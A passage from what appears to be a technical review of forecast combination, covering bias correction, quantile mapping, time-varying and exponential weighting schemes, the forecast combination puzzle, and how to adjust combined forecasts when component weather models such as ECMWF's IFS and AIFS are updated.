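Correction helps if γ is less than 2ρ, and the best choice is γ = ρ. Subtracting half the last error (γ = 0.5) therefore helps when ρ exceeds 0.25, while subtracting all of it (γ = 1), as in an intercept correction, helps only when ρ exceeds 0.5. With γ = 0.5 and the airline correlation of 0.54, the formula gives 0.71, close to the actual 0.69.

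Liu and Vasnev then applied the method to the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to mid-2025. Errors in such averages tend to persist, and Liu and Vasnev cite earlier findings that consensus forecasts react too little to news, even though individual forecasters tend to overreact. The table gives the RMSE relative to the uncorrected average, using the best fixed γ for each case and excluding 2020 to 2022. The consumer price data start in 1981.

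| Variable | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Consumer prices | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the first three variables, the best γ fell from 0.5 at one quarter to 0.2 at four. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because Liu and Vasnev chose γ with hindsight. When they estimated it from earlier data instead, the ratio at four quarters was 1.02 for unemployment and about 1.00 for the rest.

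Including the pandemic years reversed the result for unemployment. At γ = 0.5, the correction raised the one-quarter RMSE by 16%, because each huge error carried over into the next forecast. For GDP the correction still gave a 10% gain. Its best recent results were for consumer prices from 2022 to mid-2025, with a 30% gain at γ = 0.5, but that period has only 14 quarters.

A bigger problem is that the one-quarter results use an error that forecasters don't yet have, because participants answer in the middle of a quarter, before its outcome is published. When Liu and Vasnev used the newest available error, which is one quarter older, the best fixed γ improved unemployment by about 1% and the other variables hardly at all. With γ at 0.5, the RMSE rose by 6% for unemployment, 10% for GDP, 9% for industrial production and 15% for consumer prices. They also tried replacing the missing outcome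 with the participants' own estimate for the current quarter, which improved unemployment by 5% and the others by almost nothing. The survey results therefore support the correction only where outcomes arrive quickly.

Liu and Vasnev also compared correcting bias before averaging with correcting it after, using unemployment forecasts from six regular participants. The table shows MSEs from 2006 to 2019 relative to the simple average.

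| Method | Relative MSE |
| --- | --- |
| Simple average | 1.00 |
| Simple average, half of last error removed | 0.51 |
| Estimated minimum-variance weights | 1.03 |
| Estimated weights, half of last error removed | 0.59 |
| Weights and γ estimated together | 0.53 |
| Each forecaster corrected separately, then averaged | 1.21 |

These gains again depend on having the previous quarter's error in time. The separate corrections in the last row did badly because the method estimated new coefficients for each of the six people from short records, not because correcting before averaging is worse in itself. Subtracting half of each forecaster's last error and then averaging would have given the same forecast as the second row.

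Liu and Vasnev prove that if the forecaster predicts the combined error as well as the available information allows, the choice of weights doesn't matter, because every corrected combination becomes the same forecast. That forecast is the expected outcome given the available information. In this test the weights still made a difference, and the corrected simple average was the most accurate.

In one of Liu and Vasnev's simulations, two forecasts ran for 120 periods, and halfway through, the correlation between successive errors fell from 0.8 to 0.2 for one forecast and from 0.6 to 0.1 for the other. After the break, the corrected average had 1.11 times the MSE of the uncorrected one with γ fixed at 0.5, and 1.21 times with γ estimated from all past errors. The formula above gives about 1.10 for the fixed case, since successive errors of the average have a correlation of only about 0.15. Estimating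 γ gave worse results because the estimate still reflected the earlier, more persistent errors. In the first 12 periods after the break, the MSE ratio with estimated γ was 1.35.

Both versions still looked about 26% better than no correction over the whole record, because the large, persistent errors before the break dominated the average. When persistence rose instead, the post-break ratios were 0.55 for the fixed γ and 0.62 for the estimated one. So a fixed γ of 0.5 is a reasonable default, but the forecaster should keep checking that the recent correlation is above 0.25.

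### Corrections that depend on the forecast

All of these corrections shift a forecast by the same amount whether it is high or low. But a weather model may run too cool on hot days and too warm on cold ones. Regression handles this by replacing the forecast f with a + cf, where a and c are fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. Weather services call this model output statistics, or MOS.

Quantile mapping uses the two distributions separately:

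1. Collect the model's past forecasts for a place, season and lead time, and the temperatures observed there in the same season.
2. Find the percentile of today's forecast among the past forecasts.
3. Issue the observed temperature at that percentile.

In quantile mapping, if a forecast of 30°C is at the 90th percentile of the model's July forecasts, and the 90th percentile of observed July temperatures is 32°C, the corrected forecast is 32°C. The method doesn't use information about which forecast went with which outcome, so the correction doesn't account for how well the forecasts predict the outcomes.

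Suppose that forecasts and outcomes are both normally distributed, with standard deviation s and correlation r. Quantile mapping then only removes the difference in means, and its MSE is 2(1 − r)s². Regression also pulls the forecast towards the average, and its MSE is (1 − r²)s². At short lead times, with r = 0.95, the MSEs are almost equal, at 0.10s² for quantile mapping and 0.0975s² for regression. At r = 0.6, they are 0.80s² and 0.64s². But the regression forecasts then vary only 60% as much as real temperatures, so they will usually understate a heat wave.

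Hamill (2021), in *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States*, found much the same pattern in real forecasts. He corrected one weather model's temperature forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, training on 2000 to 2018 and testing on 2019. An exponentially weighted bias term improved accuracy by the equivalent of one to three days of lead time. For example, its three-day forecasts were nearly as good as the raw one-day forecasts. Quantile mapping had slightly larger errors. Of these three methods, regression had the smallest errors beyond about a day and a half, but its forecasts varied less than the actual temperatures. The most accurate method was a regression that combined the raw forecast with the bias estimates from the exponentially weighted term and quantile mapping.

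The methods trained on 2000 to 2018 produced forecasts that were slightly too warm in 2019. The exponentially weighted term, which kept updating, had the smallest bias. All the forecasts came from one model version, so a model upgrade can't explain the change in bias. Regression still had the lowest RMSE at most lead times because the warm bias was small.

A running bias term can also correct regression forecasts. Glahn tested this at 1,319 US stations in 2011 and 2012, in *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*. In the cold season, the 11-day forecasts for the central states ran 3°F too cold, and a forgetting factor of 0.05 cut this to 0.6°F. Forgetting factors of 0.075 and 0.1 usually left even less bias in the temperature forecasts, but beyond six days they made the average absolute error larger than it was without correction. Only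 the two smallest factors tested, 0.025 and 0.05, reduced the error consistently.

At Appleton, Minnesota, corrections with the larger factors also came too late. With a factor of 0.1, the correction swung from −5.0°F in March to +2.5°F in October, and by the time it peaked, the run of cold forecasts that had caused the peak was over.

Corrections with short memories do best in steady weather. Cheng and Steenburgh (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of MOS, running-mean bias removal, and Kalman filter techniques*, compared regression with two short-memory methods over the western United States, one of them a seven-day running mean. According to Glahn, they found regression more accurate for temperature except in calm, settled spells. UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, warns in its forecaster training that a correction learned under one weather pattern can make forecasts worse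 when the pattern changes. In its example, a model has run too warm over long-lasting snow. If the snow melts in a warm spell, the correction keeps cooling the forecasts after the reason for it has gone. The US National Blend of Models also relies on an exponentially weighted correction, and a later section describes its failure in a heat wave.

Quantile mapping has a different weakness when the climate is changing, because its percentiles come from past data. Pierce, Cayan and colleagues applied several bias-correction methods to daily maximum temperatures and precipitation from 21 climate models. They found that quantile mapping could alter a model's projected change in mean temperature by up to 2°C.

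## Weights that change over time

After correcting the component models for bias, the forecaster must still set their weights, and the best weights can change for reasons other than bias. An update may shrink one model's random errors, or two models may start to use the same input data, making their errors more similar. Some forecasters let the weights change instead of correcting bias, hoping that they will shift toward whichever model is currently less biased.

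### Inverse-MSE weights on recent errors

The simplest scheme recomputes Bates and Granger's inverse-MSE weights at every step from the last m errors. In the running example, two models have uncorrelated random errors of variance 1, and their biases swap from (0, 2) to (2, 0). After k new errors, the window's expected MSE is 1 + 4k/m for model 1 and 5 − 4k/m for model 2, so the weight on model 1 is about (5 − 4k/m)/6. With a 30-day window, that weight takes 15 days to fall from 5/6 to one half, and until then the combined forecast is less accurate than an equally weighted one.

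Abellan and Johnson (2026), in *When the Models Compete, the Forecast Wins*, tested a similar scheme at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They blended the global weather models of ECMWF and the Bureau (ACCESS), using both single runs and ensembles, with weights proportional to the inverse of each component's root mean squared error over the past 30 days. Taking the square root makes the weights less extreme, so in the running example they start at 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 0.83 and 0.17.

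The test covered temperature, dewpoint and wind speed from December to February and from June to August. The blend improved forecasts most for temperature and dewpoint at longer lead times, where it beat both individual models and blends with fixed weights. It improved wind speed forecasts less, and it did slightly worse in small areas with few observations or complex terrain.

Abellan and Johnson applied no bias correction. They attribute part of the gain to biases of opposite sign, since one model was often too warm at hours when the other was too cold. Such a gain can disappear when one model's bias changes. Suppose the biases are +1 and −1 and the random errors are again uncorrelated with variance 1. The models get equal weights, the biases cancel and the MSE is 0.5. If an update then removes the second model's bias, the weights settle at 0.41 and 0.59, which gives the blend a bias of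 0.41 and raises its MSE to 0.69. A bias-corrected average would be a harder benchmark for the blend than fixed weights on raw forecasts.

### Regression with moving coefficients

Diebold and Pauly proposed two ways to let regression weights change. Rolling weighted least squares refits the combining regression at every step and counts recent residuals more heavily than old ones. In a time-varying-parameter regression, the coefficients follow either a random walk or a fixed function of time, such as a trend.

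The random-walk version treats the weight as a hidden state, which a Kalman filter tracks in much the same way as it tracks a bias. Suppose the weights sum to one and w is the weight on model 1. Let g be the gap between the two forecasts, f₁ − f₂, and let P be the variance of the current estimate of w. After each outcome, the forecaster:

1. adds q to P, because the true weight may have moved
2. computes the gain K = Pg/(g²P + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the combined forecast's random error
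3. subtracts K times the combined forecast's error from w
4. multiplies P by 1 − Kg.

Suppose P is 0.04 after step 1, σ² is 0.5, model 1's forecast was 2 above model 2's, and the combined forecast was 1 too high. The gain is 0.12, so w falls by 0.12. If the forecasts had differed by only 0.2, the same miss would have lowered w by 0.016, because a miss is weak evidence about which model to trust when the two nearly agree.

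A common bias makes these weights noisier. If both models in the example forecast 2 too high, the squared error of the equally weighted average rises from 0.5 to 4.5. A regression without a constant treats all of this error as noise, so the variance of the estimated weight is nine times as large, though the common bias doesn't shift the weight on average.

Adding the constant to the hidden state lets the filter track bias as well. But if model 1's forecast exceeds model 2's by nearly the same amount every day, lowering the constant and lowering model 1's weight have nearly the same effect on the combined forecast. The filter then splits the correction between them according to how fast the forecaster has allowed each to change. The bias estimate usually needs to change faster than the weights, so the constant should get the larger q.

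Kalman-filter weights can also turn negative. To prevent this, Billio and colleagues (2013) let a hidden score for each model follow a random walk and made the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The weights are then always positive and sum to one, but the combined forecast is no longer linear in the scores, so the Kalman filter doesn't apply exactly. They used a particle filter instead, which simulates many possible paths for the scores and keeps those that fit the outcomes best.

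Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, added a term that raises the weights of models that differ from the rest. Their method was more accurate than equal weights, Bayesian model averaging and the same method without the term, both for monthly oil prices and for US inflation and growth. They warn that rewarding difference alone can overvalue a persistently poor model. Drift adds to that risk, because a model that has just become biased may look more different from the others.

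### Regimes and smooth paths

Elliott and Timmermann (2005), in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, let the weights depend on a hidden state that can switch, such as a calm or a turbulent economy. The forecaster estimates a set of weights for each state from all past data. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the probability of each state with Bayes' rule, then averages the weights over those probabilities for the next forecast. The method performed well when Elliott and Timmermann used it to combine survey forecasts with time-series models for a variety of macroeconomic variables.

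Regime switching can change the weights sharply after a single outcome. Suppose the two states in the running example are biases of (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the forecaster puts a 95% probability on the first. The weight on model 1 is then 0.80. On the next date, the errors are 2.1 and 0.3, which are about 37 times as likely in the second state, so the probability of that state rises from 5% to 66%. If there is a 5% chance of switching between dates, the probability of the second state for the next forecast is 64%, and the weight on model 1 falls to 0.41.

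This speed is possible only if the state has occurred before. A recession may resemble earlier recessions, but a model update usually produces a new bias. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, also make weights depend on the regime. They separate the error that all forecasters share from each forecaster's own error and let the links between forecasters differ before and after a break. Their combinations beat equal weights on the European Central Bank's survey. Lee and Seregina consider only breaks that have already happened, not breaks between the forecast and its outcome.

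Nonparametric methods assume only that the weights change smoothly, without specifying states or a random walk. To estimate the weights for a given date, the forecaster fits the combining regression, giving nearby dates more influence than distant ones. In the middle of a record, the fit can use dates on both sides. At the end it can use only past dates, so the estimated weights lag behind a trend, as they do with a rolling window. Fitting a straight-line trend to the weights removes the lag if the drift is steady, but the estimate for the latest date has about four times the variance of a plain average over the same window. A sudden jump in the weights violates the smoothness assumption, and the method spreads it over many dates.

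### Exponential weights and fixed share

Online learning is a branch of machine learning in which a method updates after every outcome. Its standard rule for combining forecasts multiplies each component's weight by exp(−η × loss), then rescales the weights to sum to one. The loss is usually the squared error, and η is the learning rate. Because the factors multiply, each weight is proportional to exp(−η × total loss so far).

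*From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) compares several ways to set the rate η. A rate of zero keeps the weights equal, and a very high one puts all the weight on the component with the smallest total loss (follow-the-leader). The right rate also depends on the units of the loss. Squared errors in degrees Fahrenheit are 3.24 times as large as the same errors in Celsius, so the weights react 3.24 times as fast at the same rate.

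These rules have guarantees that require no assumptions about how the errors arise. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, a suitable constant rate keeps the total loss over T forecasts within √(T log K / 2) of that of the best of K components. For five components and 1,000 forecasts, that is about 28, or 0.028 per forecast. But the comparison is with a single component used throughout. If the biases in the running example swap halfway through the record, each model has an MSE of 3 over the full record and equal weights have 1.5, so matching the better single model would be a poor result.

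Suppose one of two models has a loss 1 higher than the other's at each of 40 steps. This is the expected gap in squared error between an unbiased model and an equally noisy one with a bias of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the worse model's weight falls to exp(−20) times the other's, or about 2 billionths. If the gap then reverses, the weights take another 40 steps to become equal again, whatever the learning rate, because they are equal only when the total losses are.

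The fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, keeps the losing model within reach. After each update, the forecaster mixes in a small share s of equal weights:

wᵢ = (1 − s) × updated wᵢ + s/n.

With a share of 2%, the losing model's weight stops falling at about 2.5%. After the reversal, it passes 50% in seven steps and reaches 84% in ten. Keeping 2.5% on the worse model in calm periods adds at most 0.025 to the average loss in this example. Another remedy is to multiply the accumulated losses by 0.95 at each step, so that older losses count less. The two weights are then equal by the 13th step after the reversal.

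A component may be useful only occasionally, so letting its weight vanish can make later forecasts worse. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* is based on the idea that individual shop prices help to predict British inflation after large shocks but not otherwise. It uses its scan test to include the shop-price forecasts only where they have improved accuracy for some stretch of months.

A learning rate that is too high can also put nearly all the weight on one model by luck, and fixed share does little to prevent this. Suppose two models are equally good, with independent errors of variance 1. At a rate of 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes randomly at each step, with a standard deviation of 1. After 16 steps, there is a nearly even chance that one model has more than 95% of the weight. The combined forecast then has an MSE close to 1, compared with 0.5 with equal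 weights.

Ballarin and colleagues used these rules to forecast quarterly US GDP growth with a large set of neural networks that differed in their settings and random starting parameters. The adaptive rules, especially follow-the-leader, beat simple averages and rolling-MSE weights. The best results had an MSE 54% below that of always predicting the historical mean. Follow-the-leader suits a set in which some components are consistently better. The paper's theoretical results also assume that each component's expected loss stays constant, so they don't cover bias drift.

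The components can also be copies of one model fitted on different windows. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) combines such copies using a rule with a stronger guarantee: in the long run, it does as well as the best fixed weighted average of the copies, not just the best single copy. In the example where the biases swap halfway, the best fixed weights are equal, which gives an MSE of 1.5, compared with 3 for the best single model.

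### A simulation with redrawn biases

In *The robustness of forecast combination in unstable environments*, Zhao (2020) compared such algorithms on simulated forecast errors. Each forecaster's error consisted of a bias, individual noise and a shock with variance 1 that affected all forecasters equally. The simulations had 5 or 30 forecasters and 300 periods, with the first 60 periods used for training. In one experiment, Zhao redrew every forecaster's bias from the same range at period 181.

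Sancetta's shrinkage algorithm raises the weights of components that would have moved the combined forecast closer to the outcome. It then raises any weight below half the equal share to that level and scales down the rest. Zhao ran it at two learning rates. The aggressive algorithm belongs to the AFTER family, which uses exponential weights with a rate of about one half on errors scaled by their past size. This version also penalises outliers.

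The table shows results for 30 forecasters with biases between 1 and 2 and individual noise of variance 1. Each MSE is relative to that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The first column is the rise in relative MSE just after the break, averaged over 12 periods. The inverse-MSE and aggressive methods estimated error variances from the last 24 periods.

| Method | Rise after the break | Whole record, no break | Whole record, with break |
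| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse MSE | 4% | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| Shrinkage, slower rate | 13% | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| Shrinkage, faster rate | 9% | 0.875 | 0.886 |
| Aggressive (AFTER) | over 30% | 0.898 | 0.986 |

The last two columns, which cover the whole record, show almost none of the damage that the break did to the first three methods. The aggressive algorithm lost most of its advantage even over the whole record, and 120 periods after the break its relative MSE was still 10% worse than before it, while the others had recovered.

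Inverse-MSE weights were robust here mainly because they stayed close to equal. A forecaster with a bias of 1 has an MSE of 3 and one with a bias of 2 has an MSE of 6, so the best forecaster gets only about twice the weight of the worst. Such weights can't do much harm when the biases change, but they also can't improve much on equal weights.

None of the methods came near what bias correction could achieve. The simple average has an MSE of about 3.3, of which 2.25 is squared bias. Subtracting the forecasters' current biases would lower that MSE to about 1.03. Positive weights that sum to one leave a bias of at least 1, because every forecaster's bias is at least that large, so with the common shock the combination's MSE can't fall below 2. Zhao's best method in this setting with a break gives equal weights to forecasters who have usually beaten the average and drops the rest. Its MSE was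 0.825 times that of the simple average, or about 2.7.

With 30 forecasters, biases between 0 and 1, and noise of variance 4, the aggressive algorithm had about three times the MSE of the simple average, whether or not there was a break. When all 30 forecasters were equally accurate, its MSE could be five to ten times that of the simple average. The algorithm does worse because its weights respond to noise. Zhao therefore recommends combining fewer forecasts, resetting the weights to be equal from time to time or after an obvious break, and keeping a modest share of the weight on the simple average.

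Zhao then tested these ideas on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using only outcomes published at the time. Each quarter, he sorted the forecasters into five groups by past accuracy, averaged within each group and applied the algorithms to the five averages. For consumer prices one quarter ahead, from 2000 on, the aggressive algorithm's MSE was 0.58 times the simple average's, and the inverse-MSE method's was 0.86 times. At two to four quarters ahead, neither beat the simple average. For unemployment, the gains were moderate and extended to longer horizons. Without the grouping, the MSEs were on average 9% higher.

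### Why equal weights are hard to beat

These mixed results are typical of the forecast combination puzzle. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* documented it in simulations and in US national product forecasts from four well-known forecasters. The estimated weights were so unstable that the combined forecasts often did no better than a simple average, or even than some of the individual forecasts.

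Estimation error is the most common explanation, and Kim and colleagues give a formula for its effect when two models are combined. Uncertainty about the estimated weight ŵ adds var(ŵ) × var(f₁ − f₂) to the variance of the combined forecast, where f₁ and f₂ are the two models' forecasts. For two uncorrelated models with variance 1, the added variance is about 0.5/m, the figure used earlier.

The error added by estimating weights grows quickly with the number of components. If n components have independent normal errors with equal variance, equal weights are optimal, and estimating minimum-variance weights from m past errors instead raises the MSE by a fraction (n − 1)/(m − n) on average. With 60 past errors, the average increase is 7% for 5 components and 97% for 30.

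Correlated errors make regression weights more erratic. With two equally good models, an error correlation of 0.9 and 20 past errors, the regression weight on one model has a standard deviation of about 0.5 around its true value of 0.5, so it often falls below 0 or rises above 1. The inverse-MSE weight has a standard deviation of only 0.05, because a shared error raises both models' MSEs together. This stability is why weights that ignore the correlation tend to work better in practice. The erratic regression weights reduce accuracy less than their spread suggests, because the two forecasts are so similar that the split between them has little effect. But they can cause large errors when one model's bias shifts, because a weight of 1.5 on that model adds 1.5 times the shift to the combined forecast.

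The gain from optimal weights may be small even when they are known exactly. As described in the first section, Elliott found that a large common error makes the relative gain small. According to Ballarin and colleagues, Elliott and Liao showed in 2026 that the possible gain can be small under realistic restrictions on the errors, even without estimation error. Lee and Seregina argue that equal weights succeed partly because forecasters use the same public information and make the same mistakes.

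Drift also makes estimated weights less accurate, and a longer record doesn't solve the problem. To avoid estimating weights from a short record, *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series, each a mixture of two standard forecasting models with known weights. The network then estimates the weights for a new series directly. The weights in the basic simulation are constant within each series, so the method addresses estimation error but not drift.

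### Shrinking towards equal weights

The puzzle doesn't mean that estimated weights contain no information. A forecaster can move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones:

w = λ × estimated weights + (1 − λ)/n.

Let G be the extra MSE from using equal weights instead of the best weights, and V the average extra MSE from estimating the weights. Suppose a mixture gives a share λ to the estimated weights and 1 − λ to equal weights. If the estimates are right on average, the mixture's expected extra MSE is λ²V + (1 − λ)²G. This is smallest at λ = G/(G + V), where it equals GV/(G + V), which is less than either G or V.

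For example, suppose two models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. The best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which give an MSE of 0.667, while equal weights give 0.75. Weights estimated from ten past errors also have an expected MSE of 0.75. Averaging the estimated and equal weights lowers the expected MSE to 0.708, which is half the possible gain over equal weights.

G and V have to be estimated from the data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) proposes choosing λ from how accurate the components are and how much they differ. A forecaster could also choose λ in a walk-forward test, but a long stable record favours a λ that is too high after a break.

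Shrinkage also limits the loss when the weights are out of date. In the running example, the fitted weights of 5/6 and 1/6 have an MSE of 0.83 before the biases swap and 3.5 afterwards. Shrinking them halfway to equal weights, to 2/3 and 1/3, raises the MSE before the swap by 0.17, to 1.0, and lowers the MSE afterwards by 1.17, to 2.33. Sancetta's minimum weights and the fixed-share rule make the same kind of trade-off.

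### Which schemes deal with bias

Most schemes that change the weights over time only shift the combined forecast towards less biased models. The table shows what each scheme does with the two kinds of bias, assuming the forecaster has not corrected the components first.

| Scheme | Bias specific to one model | Bias that all models share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse-MSE or exponential weights | Weight moves to less biased models | Stays in full |
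| Regression weights that sum to one, no constant | Weight moves, and opposite biases may offset each other | Stays in full |
| Regression or Kalman filter with a moving constant | The constant removes it, after a lag | The constant removes it, after a lag |
| Regime switching with a constant for each regime | The constant removes it if the regime has occurred before | The constant removes it if the regime has occurred before |
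| Any weights on raw and corrected copies | Falls as the corrected copies gain weight | Falls as the corrected copies gain weight |

A shared bias also distorts inverse-MSE weights. If two unbiased models have MSEs of 1 and 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If both models start forecasting 3 units too high, their MSEs rise to 10 and 13 and their weights become 0.57 and 0.43, although the best weights for reducing random error are still 0.8 and 0.2. This is another reason to compute the weights from bias-corrected errors.

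The last row of the table turns a weighting scheme into a bias correction. If B is the estimated bias of a forecast f, a weight of λ on the corrected copy gives

λ(f − B) + (1 − λ)f = f − λB,

which subtracts a share λ of the estimated bias. The weights then decide how much of the correction to apply, and they do so by comparing the recent accuracy of the corrected and uncorrected forecasts.

Kim and colleagues use this idea in a method meant to improve a forecast that the user can't retrain, without ever making it much worse. The method combines the original forecast, a copy with a correction fitted once on earlier data, and a copy whose correction follows recent errors. Exponential weights set each one's share of the combined forecast, using only errors that are already known. To avoid starting from arbitrary weights, the method first runs the updates on data set aside beforehand.

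Either correction alone can raise the error. In one test, a fixed correction lowered the error on one data set by 7.5% and raised it on another by 5.2%. Kim and colleagues tested the combination on seven data sets with four machine-learned forecasting models, two of them large pretrained ones. Across the 28 cases, its effect ranged from a 0.15% increase in error to an 11.5% decrease. For the grid operators' electricity forecasts, single corrections raised the MSE by as much as 102% where the published forecast was already very accurate. The combination improved these forecasts by between almost nothing and 57%, when scored on the provisional figures it had learned from.

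The 0.15% is the worst result in these tests, not a guaranteed limit. The method also needs corrections that change little before outcomes arrive. If a correction adapts within a day but outcomes arrive a month late, the weights reflect the accuracy of a month-old correction, which may have little in common with the current one.

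## When a component model is updated

Bias terms and moving weights respond to a change in a component only after its errors have revealed it. When an update causes the change, the forecaster often knows the date beforehand and can compare the two versions directly. The work then goes in this order:

1. Keep a log of every component's versions.
2. Read the change notice before the update takes effect.
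3. Run the old and new versions side by side.
4. Add the measured change in bias to the old bias estimate.
5. Keep the component's weight, reset it, or shrink it for a while.

### Version logs and change notices

Each log entry should give the version number, the date and hour of that version's first forecast, and a note of what changed, because the model's name alone does not identify the version. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) used ECMWF's physical model, the IFS, as a benchmark for rainfall over Africa from 2020 to 2025. The IFS went through several versions in those years, and the 27 June 2023 version refined the ensemble's grid from about 18 km to 9 km. The paper therefore warns against reading much into small differences between the IFS and the other models.

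Machine-learned models change quickly too. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF ran three versions of AIFS during 2025. Version 1.0.0 replaced 0.2.1 on 25 February, and 1.1.0 followed on 27 August to correct a problem with the rainfall forecasts. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the IFS, so a new IFS version can shift AIFS forecasts even when AIFS is unchanged. The log should therefore record the version of the system that supplies a component's inputs.

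A forecaster can use a change notice to decide which corrections to check. ECMWF's notice for a new version of AIFS ENS, the ensemble form of AIFS, lists new variables, limits that keep some variables physically possible, an extra year of training data and new default file names. Such limits can change a rainfall bias. The extra training year affects tests of the model on past dates, and an unexpected file name can cause the component to be missing from the pool for a day.

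### Running the two versions side by side

When both versions forecast the same event, the outcome cancels from the difference between their errors:

new error − old error = new forecast − old forecast.

The average difference between the forecasts therefore measures the change in bias before any outcomes are known. This is a large advantage when outcomes arrive late, as with the year-ahead growth forecasts described earlier, whose errors take at least five quarters to appear.

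The comparison is also precise if the two versions make similar errors. Suppose each version's errors have variance 1 and the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the two errors then has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. With 20 paired runs, the standard error of the change in bias is √(0.2/20) = 0.10. Estimating the new version's bias from 20 of its own errors would give a standard error of √(1/20) = 0.22.

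The forecaster can estimate the new version's bias by adding the average change in the forecasts to the old bias estimate. If the old version ran 1.5 too high and the new forecasts are on average 0.9 lower, the new bias estimate is 0.6. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the old estimate and the change. If the errors have a variance of 1, an old estimate based on 100 of them has a variance of 0.01. If the change also has a variance of about 0.01, the new estimate has a variance of about 0.02, or a standard error of 0.14. Estimating the bias this precisely from the new version's errors alone would take 50 errors.

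A running bias average continues from the transferred value. A regression constant must instead fall by the component's weight times the change in the component's bias. In the running example, an update removed model 2's bias of 2, and the outdated constant of −1 then tripled the combined forecast's MSE. The change in bias is −2 and the weight is one half, so the constant should rise by 1, to zero, which returns the MSE to 0.5.

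The method loses its advantage as the versions' errors become less correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change is 0.22, which is no better than that from estimating the new bias directly. The correlation is likely to be lower at long lead times, because small differences between two weather simulations grow.

Twenty consecutive days also cover only one season. The US weather service's 2001 comparison, described earlier, covered February and March, and one fault it exposed concerned how snow reflects sunlight. That fault would have little effect on most July forecasts, so a correction transferred from that comparison might not suit the summer.

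Moldovan and colleagues avoided this problem by running the previous and revised versions of AIFS over the whole of 2023, a year outside both versions' training data. The revised version's scores were about 4 to 6% better overall. The old version had forecast light rain (under 1 mm) far too often, and the revision largely fixed this. When they retrained the revised model without the rule that keeps rainfall from going negative, its rainfall forecasts were about as good as the old version's, so the rule accounts for most of the improvement in rainfall. A correction that reduced the old version's light rain would now remove rain that the revised version forecasts correctly.

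### Keep, reset or shrink the weight

Once the forecaster has corrected the bias, the old weight is usually good enough. Suppose an update reduces the typical error of one of two equally good, uncorrelated models by 5%, so its MSE falls from 1 to 0.90. Its best weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.526, and keeping equal weights raises the combined MSE by 0.3%. Missing a bias shift of half a standard deviation in the same model would raise it by 13%. Twenty paired runs of the old and new versions could hardly detect the improvement. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the estimated ratio of their error variances has a standard error of about 20%, twice the 10% reduction in MSE.

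Resetting the weight to an equal share makes sense when the new version is really a different model, because the old weight was fitted to the previous model's errors. In February 2021, for example, the German weather service replaced its regional model, COSMO-D2, with ICON-D2.

Shrinking an updated model's weight makes sense when nobody could run the old and new versions side by side. Suppose that, according to the version log, past updates typically shifted this model's bias by about one standard deviation of its random error, in either direction. Until the new version's errors are observed, the unknown shift doubles the model's expected MSE from 1 to 2. When it is combined with an unchanged model whose MSE is 1, its best weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

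After k new errors, the forecaster can estimate the shift as k/(k + 1) times the difference between their mean and the old bias. The remaining uncertainty about the shift has a variance of 1/(k + 1). The best weight on the updated model rises to 0.40 after one error, 0.45 after four and 0.48 after nine, so the weight needs to be reduced only briefly.

### Reforecasts

Reforecasts give a new version a long record on its first day. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* describes a set that, for each calendar date, uses nine start dates spread over five weeks in each of the past 20 years, with 11 model runs from each start date. This yields 1,980 values for every variable, place and lead time. ECMWF needs so many because it also estimates how extreme a forecast is. The 11 runs from one start date share much of their error, so the set provides at most about 180 independent errors for estimating an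 average bias, which gives a standard error of at least 0.07σ.

Reforecasts with a physical model take a lot of computing time. They compete for that time with improvements to the model, such as a finer grid, and a weather service must weigh one against the other, as *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* points out. Machine-learned models need far less computing to produce reforecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECMWF model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead that uses about 200 times less energy per run than the IFS, though on a much coarser grid.

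Estimating only the change in bias takes few reforecasts, because the archive already holds the old version's forecasts for past dates. Rerunning the new version on 20 of those dates, spread over the year, gives 20 pairs of forecasts. If the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.9, these pairs measure the change as precisely as 100 reforecasts would measure the new version's bias alone.

The reforecasts must start from conditions like those the model receives today, or they will measure the wrong bias. The bias of Hamill's frozen model, for example, changed when its starting conditions did. The same problem affects machine-learned models trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Schloer and colleagues note that ERA5 comes from an older IFS version with a grid of about 31 km, while current forecasts start from a newer version at about 9 km. They therefore trained the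 operational model further on ECMWF's recent starting conditions.

### Reforecasts over a model's own training years

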